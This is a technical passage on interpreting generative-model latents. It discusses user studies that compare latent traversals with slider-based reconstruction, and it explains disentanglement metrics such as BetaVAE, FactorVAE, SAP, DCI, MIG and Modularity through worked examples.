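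One commenter objected that this is close to circular, because the developer needed the labels to decide where to block the gradients, so the model only reproduced the structure that the labels had put in. The commenter compared it to training ten autoencoders, one for each digit, and stitching them together. The developer replied that the encoder presumably shares computation between digits, and that ten separate autoencoders would offer no obvious way to classify an image from its code. The developer was also surprised that such a small change to training was enough, and agreed that the model had no practical use. The commenter then withdrew the comparison.

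The objection is right about discovery, since the demonstration is no evidence that a VAE will find digit classes, or any other factor, by itself. The objection is weaker against interpretability, which does not depend on where the structure came from. Supplying the structure is one of the few dependable ways to get latents with known meanings, but someone has to decide in advance what those meanings are.

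### The same gap in other explanations

Other methods of explaining neural networks have the same problem. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and found that the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, did not change. These maps looked convincing largely because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model at all. The maps from simple gradients and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed the test. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the data, and that Guided Backprop passes on tasks designed to control for this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations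 of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced autoencoders that use text in place of latents. One language model describes another model's internal activations, and a third rebuilds the activations from the description. In a 2026 test on a small language model, researchers trained one such autoencoder that started from sensible descriptions and another that started from deliberately false ones. After training, the two recovered almost the same share of the variation in the activations, 70 and 68 per cent. The researchers counted a claim in a description as plausible if it was true of the text that the model was reading. Only 7.6 per cent of claims were plausible after the sensible start, and 0.7 per cent after the false one. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

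## An experiment on whether people understand the latents they see

A person who understands what a model's latents do should be able to set them so that the decoder draws a chosen picture. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, where people set the latents with sliders to match a target image. They also ran a more familiar test, in which people studied latent traversals or example images and then answered questions about them. People did much better with the sliders when the latents were disentangled, but their answers in the other test showed no such pattern.

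### The two tasks

In the guessing task, participants looked at one image and said whether one of its latents had a low, medium or high value. Other pictures on the screen showed what that latent does. Some participants saw latent traversals, with five rows of seven images, and others saw eight example images for each of the three answers. "Low" covered the 1st to 5th percentiles of the latent's values across the dataset, "medium" the 48th to 52nd and "high" the 95th to 99th. Participants answered two questions about each latent and learned after each answer whether it was right. Random guessing would give the right answer a third of the time.

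In the reconstruction task, participants see two images decoded from two randomly chosen codes. They adjust the first image, using one slider for each latent, to match the second. As they move a slider, the first image updates immediately, along with a percentage showing how closely the two images match. Participants have to reach 90 per cent but may skip a question after 30 seconds. Each question has a new starting image and a new target.

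For dSprites, the agreement is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i |x_i - x'_i|}{\sum_i (x_i + x'_i)},$$

where $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the brightness of pixel $i$ in the two images. For two sharp shapes of equal area, this is the fraction of the area that overlaps. A square ten pixels wide that is right in every other respect therefore has to stop within one pixel of the target's horizontal position.

The guessing task resembles a common test of classifier explanations, in which people use visualizations of a model to predict its behaviour in new cases. Ross and colleagues suspected that people can do well on such tests while ignoring the explanation. In the reconstruction task, people can make progress only by adjusting the latents.

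### Models with a known answer

To check whether a test measures understanding, one needs models that are already known to be easy or hard to understand. Ross and colleagues therefore used two synthetic datasets, dSprites and one of their own called Sinelines. Each item in Sinelines is a curve of 64 points, the sum of a straight line and a sine wave:

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5)$$

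The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

Each dataset had three models with five latents each. The ground-truth model used the factors themselves as its latents. For Sinelines it was the formula, and for dSprites it was a decoder trained to draw images from the true factor values. The second model was an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds data as a VAE does but has no KL term and encodes each item as a single point. The third was a standard VAE. On both datasets, the ground-truth model scored highest on two disentanglement metrics, followed by the VAE and then the autoencoder.

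The participants were 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Fifteen workers did each combination of dataset and task. The tasks were reconstruction, guessing with traversals, and guessing with example images. Each person worked with all three models in random order. Three graduate students also tried the tasks while thinking aloud.

### Sliders against still images

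The table gives the average share of questions that the online participants solved or answered correctly.

| Dataset and task | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, reconstruction | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| dSprites, guessing from examples | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| dSprites, guessing from traversals | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Sinelines, reconstruction | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
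| Sinelines, guessing from examples | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/435, or about 0.00011. The difference in reconstruction between the autoencoder and the ground truth is significant at this threshold on both datasets. The VAE's differences from the other two models are not, so its place in the middle is less certain. Participants also rated the difficulty of each model from 1 to 7. On dSprites they found the VAE nearly as hard as the autoencoder (6.2 against 6.9, with 4.2 for the ground truth), but on Sinelines they found it about as easy as the ground truth (4.1 against 4.0, with 5.9 for the autoencoder).

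In the guessing task, no difference between models passed the significance threshold. With example images on Sinelines, people even did better on the entangled autoencoder than on the ground truth (p = 0.003), which would look convincing if it had been the only comparison.

The participants' own impressions were no more informative. After each guess, they rated from 1 to 5 whether the latent made sense to them. With dSprites examples, the average was 3.86 for the autoencoder and 3.80 for the ground truth. With dSprites traversals, it was 3.37 and 3.41. People who saw only still images felt they understood badly entangled latents about as well as the true factors. This is the most direct evidence so far that a viewer's sense of understanding a traversal is a poor guide to the latent, although it comes from only 15 people per condition.

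### Right answers without understanding

The students who thought aloud explained how people could answer correctly without understanding the latent. One first hypothesized about what each latent meant, but found these hypotheses irrelevant to the answers. Another matched the image in the question to the most similar pictures on the screen, without trying to separate the latents.

Matching works particularly well on a poor model. The autoencoder's "low" and "high" examples for Sinelines were sometimes so alike within each group that anyone could see where a new curve belonged, whether or not the latent had a meaning.

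The opposite problem affected the ground truth. Rotation runs from 0 to 360 degrees, so "low" values lie between about 4 and 18 degrees and "high" values between about 342 and 356. A heart at 10 degrees looks much like one at 350. The oval and square are more symmetrical, so they look the same in the "medium" range around 180 degrees as well. Someone who has worked out that the latent controls rotation can therefore do little better than guess. Accuracy was close to a third, the rate for random guessing, for rotation and the phase of the sine wave, but nearly 100 per cent for shape, scale and slope.

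Sinelines had further ambiguities. When the wave is very flat, changing its frequency barely alters the curve, and at a low frequency a change in amplitude can look like a change in slope.

The layout of a traversal also affected people's accuracy. In rows of dSprites images, they answered questions about vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with horizontal position. Horizontal movement runs in the same direction as the row, which apparently makes it harder to see. Accuracy on the two positions was more even when people saw example images.

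These results do not prove that people cannot learn a latent's meaning from a traversal. The guessing task requires them to work back from an image to a value, which is harder than predicting what will happen when the value rises. A different question about the same pictures might have revealed a difference between the models. The reconstruction task also differs from the guessing task in having moving images, immediate feedback and all the latents on the screen together, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the difference in results.

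### What people did with the sliders

With the ground-truth model for dSprites, one student named all five latents during the first question. The same student could not tell what the autoencoder's sliders did. With the VAE, the student worked out that one latent changed the size and that two others moved the shape diagonally.

The student could describe the diagonal latents but found them confusing, partly because the movement was also nonlinear. The student had to experiment more to hit the target, so being able to describe an effect did not make it easy for this person to control.

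On Sinelines, another student quickly found one VAE latent for slope and one for height, but had trouble with the latents that shaped the wave. This matched measurements of which factors each latent encoded. It may explain why people rated the VAE easy on Sinelines and hard on dSprites.

People who understood the latents could often set each slider once, because they knew which way to move it and roughly how far. Those who did not understand them tended to move one slider until the agreement stopped rising, move on to the next, and then start again. One participant in a later session found this easy enough to do while holding a conversation.

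### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then used the reconstruction task on MNIST, which has digit labels but no full list of factors. They recruited another group of online workers and included 105 of them in the analysis, 15 for each of seven models. This time each person worked with only one model and was given seven questions, with a target of 75 per cent agreement.

The models were an autoencoder, a VAE, a β-TCVAE, an InfoGAN and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE. InfoGAN learns without labels. It trains a generator to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and from which some of the generator's latents can be recovered. The semi-supervised model was trained with the digit labels and had a separate latent for the digit, which participants set with ten buttons.

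| Model | Latents | Completed | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.73 | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 5.3 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 0.71 | 4.4 |

The ordinary VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder. The autoencoder and the semi-supervised model differed most clearly, but with five latents, their difference in completion (p = 0.0006) did not meet the strict significance threshold. Their difference in accumulated error, which adds up the mismatch between the images over the time a person spends on a question, met it.

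Ross and colleagues describe these results as the first evidence that methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models of real data more interpretable. The evidence is strongest for the model that received labels. Completion was higher for the unsupervised β-TCVAE than for the autoencoder, but the average accumulated error was about the same (16.0 against 15.7). A few participants with very large errors raised the β-TCVAE's average, and its median error was lower than the autoencoder's (10.5 against 14.5).

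The averages, including 0.35 for the ten-latent autoencoder, probably understate how hard the autoencoder was, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven questions. They needed 156 participants to end up with 105. They kept 88 per cent of those who worked with the ten-latent semi-supervised model but only 42 per cent of those who worked with the ten-latent autoencoder.

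#### The labels people wrote

Ten computer science students also did the MNIST task while thinking aloud, each with the autoencoder, the β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model. Five students used models with five continuous latents, and the other five used models with ten. They could type a label next to each slider.

In the five-latent autoencoder, no latent received more than one label. In the semi-supervised model, four of the five people labelled the digit latent, writing "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit", and all five wrote something about rotation or slant for another latent. Agreement about the digit is unsurprising because the model was trained with digit labels, but the images had no labels for slant.

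People agreed less on labels for the β-TCVAE. For one latent, the four labels were "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". A label like "0-1" describes what happened to certain digits but does little to help predict what the slider will do to a 4. In the ten-latent version, several people correctly marked the same latents as doing nothing.

The students' ratings followed the same order. They rated from 1 to 5 whether they understood what many of the latents meant, and gave the semi-supervised model an average of 3.6 with five latents and 2.4 with ten. The autoencoder averaged 1.4.

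One objection to such ratings is that people overestimate how well they understand things, a tendency psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Ross and colleagues reply that an illusion would not explain why people felt they understood the same models, why they chose similar labels, or why their performance improved most consistently over the questions for the interpretable models. With the autoencoder, performance sometimes got worse, perhaps because people gave up. Ratings of understanding differed between the models after people had moved the sliders, but not after the guessing task, in which they had only looked at still images.

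### Could trial and error explain the results?

Ross and colleagues take seriously the possibility that participants understood none of the models, and that some models may just be easier to solve by moving the sliders at random. The MNIST autoencoder reconstructs digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE (an error of 15.5 against 25.4), so it can probably produce a wider variety of images. A person moving sliders at random would then have more wrong images to get through.

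They answer that the size of this search space does not predict the results. The semi-supervised model had a lower reconstruction error than the β-TCVAE (20.8), which suggests a larger space, yet people did better with it. The ground-truth model for Sinelines can draw every curve in the dataset exactly, and it had the highest completion rate of the three. They accept that a small search space may help, but think understanding matters more.

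The reply addresses how many images a model can generate, but not how easily someone can search them blindly. Suppose the mismatch with the target is a sum of five terms, one for each slider. Someone who moves each slider in turn to its best position then minimizes the mismatch in one pass, without knowing what any slider does. If the sliders interact, the best position for one depends on the others, and the same method takes many passes. Disentangled latents may therefore make the task easier even for people who don't understand them.

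The labels and the students' comments are better evidence against this explanation than the argument about search space, because they show that people formed correct ideas about some latents. But the online participants did not have to explain what they were doing, so their completion rates measure control over the model, which probably reflects both understanding and ease of search.

### Limits of the reconstruction task

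On MNIST, eight of the ten students commented that the percentage of agreement differed from their own sense of how similar the images were. On dSprites, as with the XYSquares images, comparing pixels does not show how far apart two shapes are until they overlap, so someone moving a shape in the right direction may see no rise in the percentage at first.

Like a traversal, the task cannot show which factors the model has missed or how the encoder treats new images. A missing factor may make the task easier, because the targets come from the model's own decoder and so never require that factor.

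The participants were crowd workers and students, and the images were simple. Experts might recognise effects that these participants missed, but they may also find traversals hard to read. In a study of eye scans, *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes links ophthalmic imaging to cardiovascular*, many traversals produced diffuse changes that were hard to interpret clinically.

The models also had no more than ten continuous latents. Ross and colleagues doubt that anyone could understand a hundred at once, unless only a few matter at a time. They suggest letting people label or group the sliders of larger models.

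### Later user studies

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) used a similar reconstruction task to study the sliders themselves. Its 138 participants tried to reproduce faces generated by StyleGAN2, an image generator trained, like InfoGAN, to fool a second network. They used between one and ten sliders, each of which moved the code along a direction that PCA had found in the model's latent space. Participants weren't shown a percentage of agreement, because some participants in the earlier experiment had watched that number and ignored what the sliders did.

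Half of each person's tasks used plain sliders. In the other half, every slider carried five preview images, in effect a small latent traversal, which updated whenever any slider moved. With previews, people made about 17 per cent fewer adjustments and overshot the right position less often. But they were not significantly faster, and their final images were not significantly closer to the target. They also did not rate the sliders as significantly easier to interpret, although many preferred the version with previews.

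The previews helped a little as the number of sliders grew. Each additional slider increased the final distance from the correct settings by 2.79 units with plain sliders and by 0.20 units less with previews. The images took between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds to update, which may have hidden some of the previews' benefit. Dang and colleagues conclude that previews taught people to use the sliders, but not necessarily to explain what each one did.

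Adding sliders made the task harder. Each one increased the number of adjustments by about 19 per cent and lowered people's ratings of how interpretable the sliders were. Dang and colleagues recommend showing no more than three to five at a time. On MNIST, the completion rate for the semi-supervised model barely fell between five and ten latents, so the difficulty an extra slider adds may depend on how clear its effect is.

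In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the preview sliders with grids of images showing directions of variation within one small region of the latent space. Fifteen students used both interfaces, each with eight directions, to reproduce pictures of wild animals. They were about as accurate with the grids as with the sliders, but needed more time and more interactions. With both interfaces, they found it slightly unclear which visual features each control changed, especially when one control affected several. Some images looked closer to the target even though they were further from it by the numerical measure, which resembles the students' earlier complaint about MNIST.

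These two studies are consistent with Ross and colleagues' finding that people do not reliably understand a latent from pictures of its effect. Neither study compares an entangled model with a disentangled one, so they do not repeat the main result. Dang and colleagues propose a study that would vary both the interface and the degree of disentanglement.

Studies of classifier explanations indirectly support using tests with a known answer. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, 240 participants tried to identify which attributes of synthetic images influenced a classifier. They did better by comparing images and the classifier's predictions than by using concept-based explanations. In *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026), 16 computer scientists explored a classifier by decoding points from a VAE's latent space. This helped them reason about what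 would change a prediction more than a static map of the data did, though the map sometimes showed class boundaries more clearly. Both studies tested what people understood about the classifier, not about individual latents.

*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing* checked whether viewers agree on names for latents. Its two authors watched animated traversals of 24 latents, each starting from 15 faces. They settled on labels for 16 latents, 14 of which they had agreed on independently. The other eight had no label or no consistent one, even though the authors had selected the model for being disentangled. Using 15 faces made it less likely that a name would fit only one starting image, but the viewers did not have to predict what a latent would do to the next face.

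## How disentanglement metrics work

A disentanglement metric replaces the viewer's judgment with a calculation. The researcher encodes images with known factor values and compares the latents with the factors. The six widely used metrics test the encoder and don't use decoded images, so they cannot show how changing a latent affects the decoded image.

To compute the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, researchers hold one factor fixed and look for latents that stop varying. SAP and DCI test how well the latents predict the factors. The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) and Modularity measure how much information each latent carries about each factor.

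One example is simple enough to score by hand, the dot at position $(x, y)$ with the diagonal latents

$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

### The BetaVAE score

The BetaVAE score is the metric that Higgins and colleagues introduced with β-VAE. Each example for the test takes five steps.

1. Pick one of the $K$ factors at random, such as scale.
2. Draw two images with the same scale, and let every other factor vary at random.
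3. Encode both images and keep the mean of each latent.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two codes, latent by latent.
5. Do this for $L$ pairs with the same factor held fixed, and average the differences:

$$z_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left|z_{1,l} - z_{2,l}\right|$$

If one latent encodes only scale, its entry in $z_{\text{diff}}$ is zero whenever scale is the fixed factor. A linear classifier learns to predict the fixed factor from many such averages, and the score is its accuracy on new ones. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier because it is too simple to disentangle the factors itself. Guessing among $K$ factors would give a score of $1/K$.

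For the diagonal latents, if $x$ is fixed, the two images differ only in $y$, by $\Delta y$. This changes $u$ by $\Delta y/\sqrt{2}$ and $v$ by $-\Delta y/\sqrt{2}$, so the absolute differences are equal. They are also equal when $y$ is fixed, and they have the same distribution in both cases. No classifier can therefore tell which factor was fixed, so the score is 50 per cent, which is chance for two factors.

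Higgins and colleagues first used the score on dSprites, where the four factors to guess were horizontal position, vertical position, scale and rotation, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Representation | BetaVAE score (%) |
|---|---|
| True factor values | 100 |
| DC-IGN (trained with some labels) | 99.3 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23 |
| PCA | 84.9 |
| InfoGAN | 73.5 |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58 |
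| Raw pixels | 45.75 |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14 |
| Independent component analysis | 42.03 |

The untrained VAE has random weights, yet it scores far above 25 per cent, and raw pixels do about as well. Two shapes in the same column of the image overlap more often than two shapes in random places, so the pixel differences probably already contain some information about the fixed factor. Training raised the ordinary VAE's score only about 17 points above that of the untrained VAE.

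PCA's high score seems to depend heavily on position. In a separate test, a linear classifier predicted the value of each factor from the whole code. For each of the two position factors, which have 32 possible values each, its accuracy was about 60 per cent with PCA, 50 per cent with the β-VAE and 18 per cent with the ordinary VAE. For rotation, it was only 6 per cent with PCA and 20 per cent with the β-VAE. Averaged over all five factors, including shape, the β-VAE was barely ahead of PCA (43.0 against 41.3 per cent). Its 14-point lead on the BetaVAE score therefore has more to do with how the code arranges the factors than with how much a linear classifier can recover.

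The figures in the table also overstate the performance of methods that often fail. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude a few runs in which training had diverged. Under this rule, a method that works in half of its runs would score as well as one that works every time.

### A perfect score with one factor missing

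Kim and Mnih found a more serious problem, which is that a model can score 100 per cent when it has captured every factor except one. Their β-VAE with three latents got this score without encoding rotation.

To see how, suppose that a model has one latent each for horizontal position, vertical position and scale, and that the average difference in a latent is 1 whenever its factor varies. The classifier then receives these inputs:

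| Fixed factor | Horizontal latent | Vertical latent | Scale latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertical position | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scale | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A linear classifier can identify a factor by elimination, even when the code contains no information about it. The classifier computes a score for each factor and picks the highest. Suppose the code captures scale and the two positions but not rotation. Each captured factor's score is minus the value of its latent, and rotation's score is always −0.5. When scale is fixed, scale gets 0, rotation −0.5 and the two positions −1, so the classifier correctly picks scale. When rotation is fixed, the other three all get −1, so the classifier correctly picks rotation.

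The classifier can identify a factor the model doesn't encode only if no other factor is missing. If the model encoded neither rotation nor scale, the classifier's inputs for the two would be identical, and it could not distinguish them.

### The FactorVAE score

Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to avoid this failure. It replaces the trained classifier with a count.

1. Pick a factor at random, and draw 100 images that share one value of it while the others vary.
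2. Encode the images and divide each latent by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, so that latents on different scales are comparable.
3. Find the latent with the lowest variance across the 100 images. This counts as one vote linking that latent to the fixed factor.
4. Repeat until there are 800 votes.

Let $V_{jk}$ be the number of votes linking latent $j$ to factor $k$. Each latent is then assigned to the factor with which it has the most votes, and the score is the share of votes that agree with the assignment:

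$$\frac{\sum_j \max_k V_{jk}}{\sum_j \sum_k V_{jk}}$$

A score of 1 means that each latent has the lowest variance only when one particular factor is fixed. Random guessing gives $1/K$, however many latents there are.

For the model without rotation, each of the four factors is fixed in about 200 of the 800 rounds. When horizontal position is fixed, the horizontal latent gets all 200 votes, and the other two latents do the same for their own factors. When rotation is fixed, all three latents keep varying and the one that varies least is random, so each gets about 67 votes. Each latent still has far more votes for its own factor than for rotation. All 200 rotation votes therefore count as errors, and the score is 600/800, or 75 per cent. The model can no longer get credit for a factor by elimination, because it needs a latent that stays still when that factor is fixed.

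Before the vote, Kim and Mnih remove every latent that has collapsed to the prior, and the repair depends on this. If the model had seven of these unused latents and they stayed in, they would vary about as much as the other three after the division in the second step. One of the seven would then have the lowest variance in roughly seven of ten rotation rounds. The majority vote would assign the unused latents to rotation, and the score would rise above 90 per cent.

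The diagonal latents do as badly on this metric as on the BetaVAE score. With $x$ fixed, $u$ and $v$ vary only through $y$, and their variances are equal. The variances are also equal with $y$ fixed, so every round is a tie and the score is at chance.

The FactorVAE score is also faster to compute than the BetaVAE score and has fewer settings. Kim and Mnih found that the BetaVAE score kept rising as they trained its classifier for longer. One evaluation took about half an hour on a graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for the FactorVAE score.

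Researchers disagree about how much the number of images per round matters. Chen and colleagues scored 20 trained VAEs and found that both metrics depended heavily on it. Averaging over more images raised the scores, narrowed the differences between models and changed their ranking. Kim and Mnih found their own metric much less sensitive, but they tested it on a single β-VAE, so they could not see whether the ranking of models would change. Chen and colleagues' result is also easy to explain, because more images make the averages less noisy. With enough images, a model can score highly even if fixing a factor makes the corresponding latent vary only slightly less than the others.

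### Predicting the factors

#### SAP

SAP stands for Separated Attribute Predictability. Kumar and colleagues begin with a table in which the entry $S_{ij}$ shows how well latent $i$, by itself, predicts factor $j$. For a numerical factor $f_j$, the entry is the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit, which equals the squared correlation:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\text{Cov}(z_i, f_j)^2}{\text{Var}(z_i)\,\text{Var}(f_j)}$$

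For a categorical factor such as shape, the entry is the accuracy of predicting the category using the best thresholds on the latent, with each category given equal weight. The entry is zero for latents that hardly vary.

For each factor, Kumar and colleagues then subtract the second-highest entry from the highest. The SAP score is the average of these gaps:

$$\text{SAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(S_{(1)j} - S_{(2)j}\right)$$

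With numerical factors, a score of 1 means that, for each factor, one latent predicts it perfectly and the others do not predict it at all. The diagonal latents $u$ and $v$ each have an $R^2$ of one half with $x$ and with $y$. The gap in $R^2$ between the two latents is therefore zero for both factors, so the score is zero.

Kumar and colleagues point out that a high SAP score does not rule out a latent that captures two factors well. The gap compares how well different latents predict the same factor, so it does not depend on what else the best latent encodes. Suppose the diagonal model loses $v$ and keeps only $u$. The dot's position can no longer be recovered, and $u$ mixes both coordinates as thoroughly as before. But no other latent now predicts either coordinate, so each gap is one half and the SAP score rises from 0 to 0.5.

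#### DCI

DCI is named after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, the three properties in Eastwood and Williams's framework. They train one predictor for each factor, with all the latents as inputs, and measure how much each predictor relies on each latent. They consider the BetaVAE score needlessly cumbersome because it requires specially sampled pairs of images, while their predictors can use any set of images with known factors.

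The importance $R_{ij}$ of latent $i$ for factor $j$ depends on the kind of predictor. For a lasso, which is a linear predictor with a penalty on large weights, $R_{ij}$ is the size of the weight on that latent. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, $R_{ij}$ reflects how often the trees split the data on that latent.

The disentanglement score looks at one latent at a time. Dividing its importances by their total gives shares $P_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the score measures how concentrated the shares are:

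$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}$$

A latent's score ranges from 0, if it matters equally for all factors, to 1, if it matters for only one. The overall score averages these scores, weighting each latent by its share of the total importance, so unused latents hardly count.

Completeness applies the same calculation to one factor at a time. With $d$ latents,

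$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tilde{P}_{ij}\log_d \tilde{P}_{ij}, \qquad \tilde{P}_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}}.$$

Completeness for a factor is 1 when its predictor uses only one latent. Informativeness is the prediction error, so lower values are better and zero is perfect.

For the diagonal latents, the right predictors are linear:

$$x = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y = \frac{u-v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

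All four weights have the same size, so every importance share is one half. Each latent's disentanglement score is

$$D_i = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} = 0,$$

and completeness is zero by the same sum. But the predictors make no errors, so informativeness is perfect. DCI is the only one of the six metrics that reports separately that the diagonal code has lost nothing.

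Eastwood and Williams write that when a model can recover the factors only up to a rotation, informativeness remains valid but disentanglement and completeness do not, because those two scores depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

The error also depends on the choice of predictor. On the teapot images, switching from the lasso to random forests cut the ordinary VAE's error from 0.37 to 0.09 and InfoGAN's from 0.23 to 0.13, so the VAE now had the lower error. A linear predictor can recover only information that is encoded linearly, while a flexible one can also recover information encoded in more complicated ways. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023) measure this by plotting prediction error against the predictor's capacity. They call a code explicit if even simple predictors do well. They also report the size of the code, because extra latents often improve the other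 scores.

### Measuring information

#### The Mutual Information Gap

The mutual information between a latent and a factor is the number of bits by which knowing the latent reduces uncertainty about the factor. It is zero if the two are independent. For a factor with a finite number of values, it is at most the factor's entropy $H$, which is the uncertainty about the factor without knowing the latent. For example, a position with 32 equally common values has an entropy of 5 bits.

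Chen and colleagues proposed the MIG as a measure that needs no classifier. Like SAP, it takes the gap between the best latent for each factor and the second best, but it measures information instead of straight-line fit:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(f_k)}\left(I(z_{(1)};f_k) - I(z_{(2)};f_k)\right)$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two latents with the most information about factor $f_k$. A score of 1 means that, for each factor, one latent determines its value exactly and the other latents carry no information about it.

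Chen and colleagues use the gap instead of the highest value alone because it lowers the score when rotated axes spread a factor over several latents or when a second latent duplicates the first. One of their β-VAEs had two rotation latents that turned the shape in opposite directions, and the BetaVAE score did not penalise this duplication.

For two normally distributed quantities with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$. Each diagonal latent has a squared correlation of one half with each coordinate, so it carries

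$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 0.5 \text{ bits}$$

about $x$ and the same about $y$. The two latents tie for both factors, and the MIG is 0.

Even a disentangled VAE will rarely have a MIG close to 1, because Chen and colleagues use the whole posterior of each latent, including its noise, while the other metrics usually use only the mean. If the position latent has a posterior variance of 0.01 and its aggregate posterior matches the prior, it carries about 3.3 bits. If position has 32 equally common values, its entropy is 5 bits, so position's term in the MIG is about 3.3/5, or 0.66, even when this latent encodes only position and no other latent encodes it. With a posterior variance of 0.25, the latent carries 1 bit and the term is only 0.2. The MIG therefore falls when a high β widens the posteriors, even if the latents still separate the factors.

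Symmetry also limits the MIG on dSprites. Rotation has 40 values, or 5.3 bits, but ovals and squares look the same at more than one angle, so the image leaves an average of 1 bit undetermined. No encoder can recover that bit, so rotation can score at most 0.81. Chen and colleagues mention redundant values like these as a possible drawback of the MIG, though they expect them only in simple datasets.

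Their best models on dSprites scored 0.53 (β-TCVAE) and 0.50 (β-VAE), and in their plots models near 0.5 already look disentangled. Scores on different metrics therefore can't be compared directly. For instance, *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an autoencoder that uses a diffusion model as its decoder. Over ten runs on 3D Shapes, the baseline averaged 0.92 on the FactorVAE score, 0.83 on DCI disentanglement and 0.22 on the MIG, so someone who saw only the MIG might think the model had failed.

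#### Modularity

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, also start from mutual information, but they measure whether each latent carries information about only one factor. They allow several latents to carry information about the same factor.

Let $m_{ij}$ be the mutual information between latent $i$ and factor $j$, and let $j^*$ be the factor about which the latent carries most information. Ridgeway and Mozer compare the latent with an ideal version that keeps the information about $j^*$ and has none about the rest. The score for the latent is

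$$1 - \frac{\sum_{j \neq j^*} m_{ij}^2}{(K-1)\,m_{ij^*}^2},$$

and Modularity is the average over latents. It is 1 if every latent carries information about one factor only, and 0 if every latent carries the same amount about all of them. Each diagonal latent carries 0.5 bits about both coordinates, which gives $1 - 0.25/0.25 = 0$.

Ridgeway and Mozer acknowledge that Modularity does not measure whether the code covers every factor. A model whose only latent encodes horizontal position has perfect Modularity, even if the images also vary in other ways. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore also report explicitness, which measures how well a linear classifier can identify each value of each factor from the whole code.

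Researchers have since used Modularity on data other than pictures of shapes. In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to evaluate a model that infers a code for the movement between consecutive frames in videos of robots and people at work. The code has four groups of latents. The model scored 0.86 on Modularity, 0.68 on the MIG and 0.88 on DCI, compared with 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60 for the best earlier model.

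Yang and colleagues call the metrics label-free because training used no labels, but the scoring compares the code with recorded robot actions, so it needs labels like any other use of these metrics. They also treated each earlier model's code as a single block. A block that describes several kinds of movement will score poorly on Modularity even if its individual latents are well separated, so some of the gap may come from how they divided the codes.

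### Thirty degrees instead of forty-five

The diagonal latents fail everything except informativeness, which makes the metrics look more alike than they are. A smaller rotation separates them. Suppose that the model turns the axes by 30 degrees:

$$u = 0.87x + 0.5y, \qquad v = 0.87y - 0.5x$$

The table gives these latents' scores, calculated from the formulas. The MIG scores are based on sorting each position into 32 equally common ranges, and the DCI scores are based on a linear predictor.

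| Metric | 45 degrees | 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | 0.5 (chance) | 1 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.5 (chance) | 1 |
| SAP | 0 | 0.5 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0 | 0.05 |
| DCI completeness | 0 | 0.05 |
| MIG | 0 | about 0.16 |
| Modularity | 0 | 0.96 |

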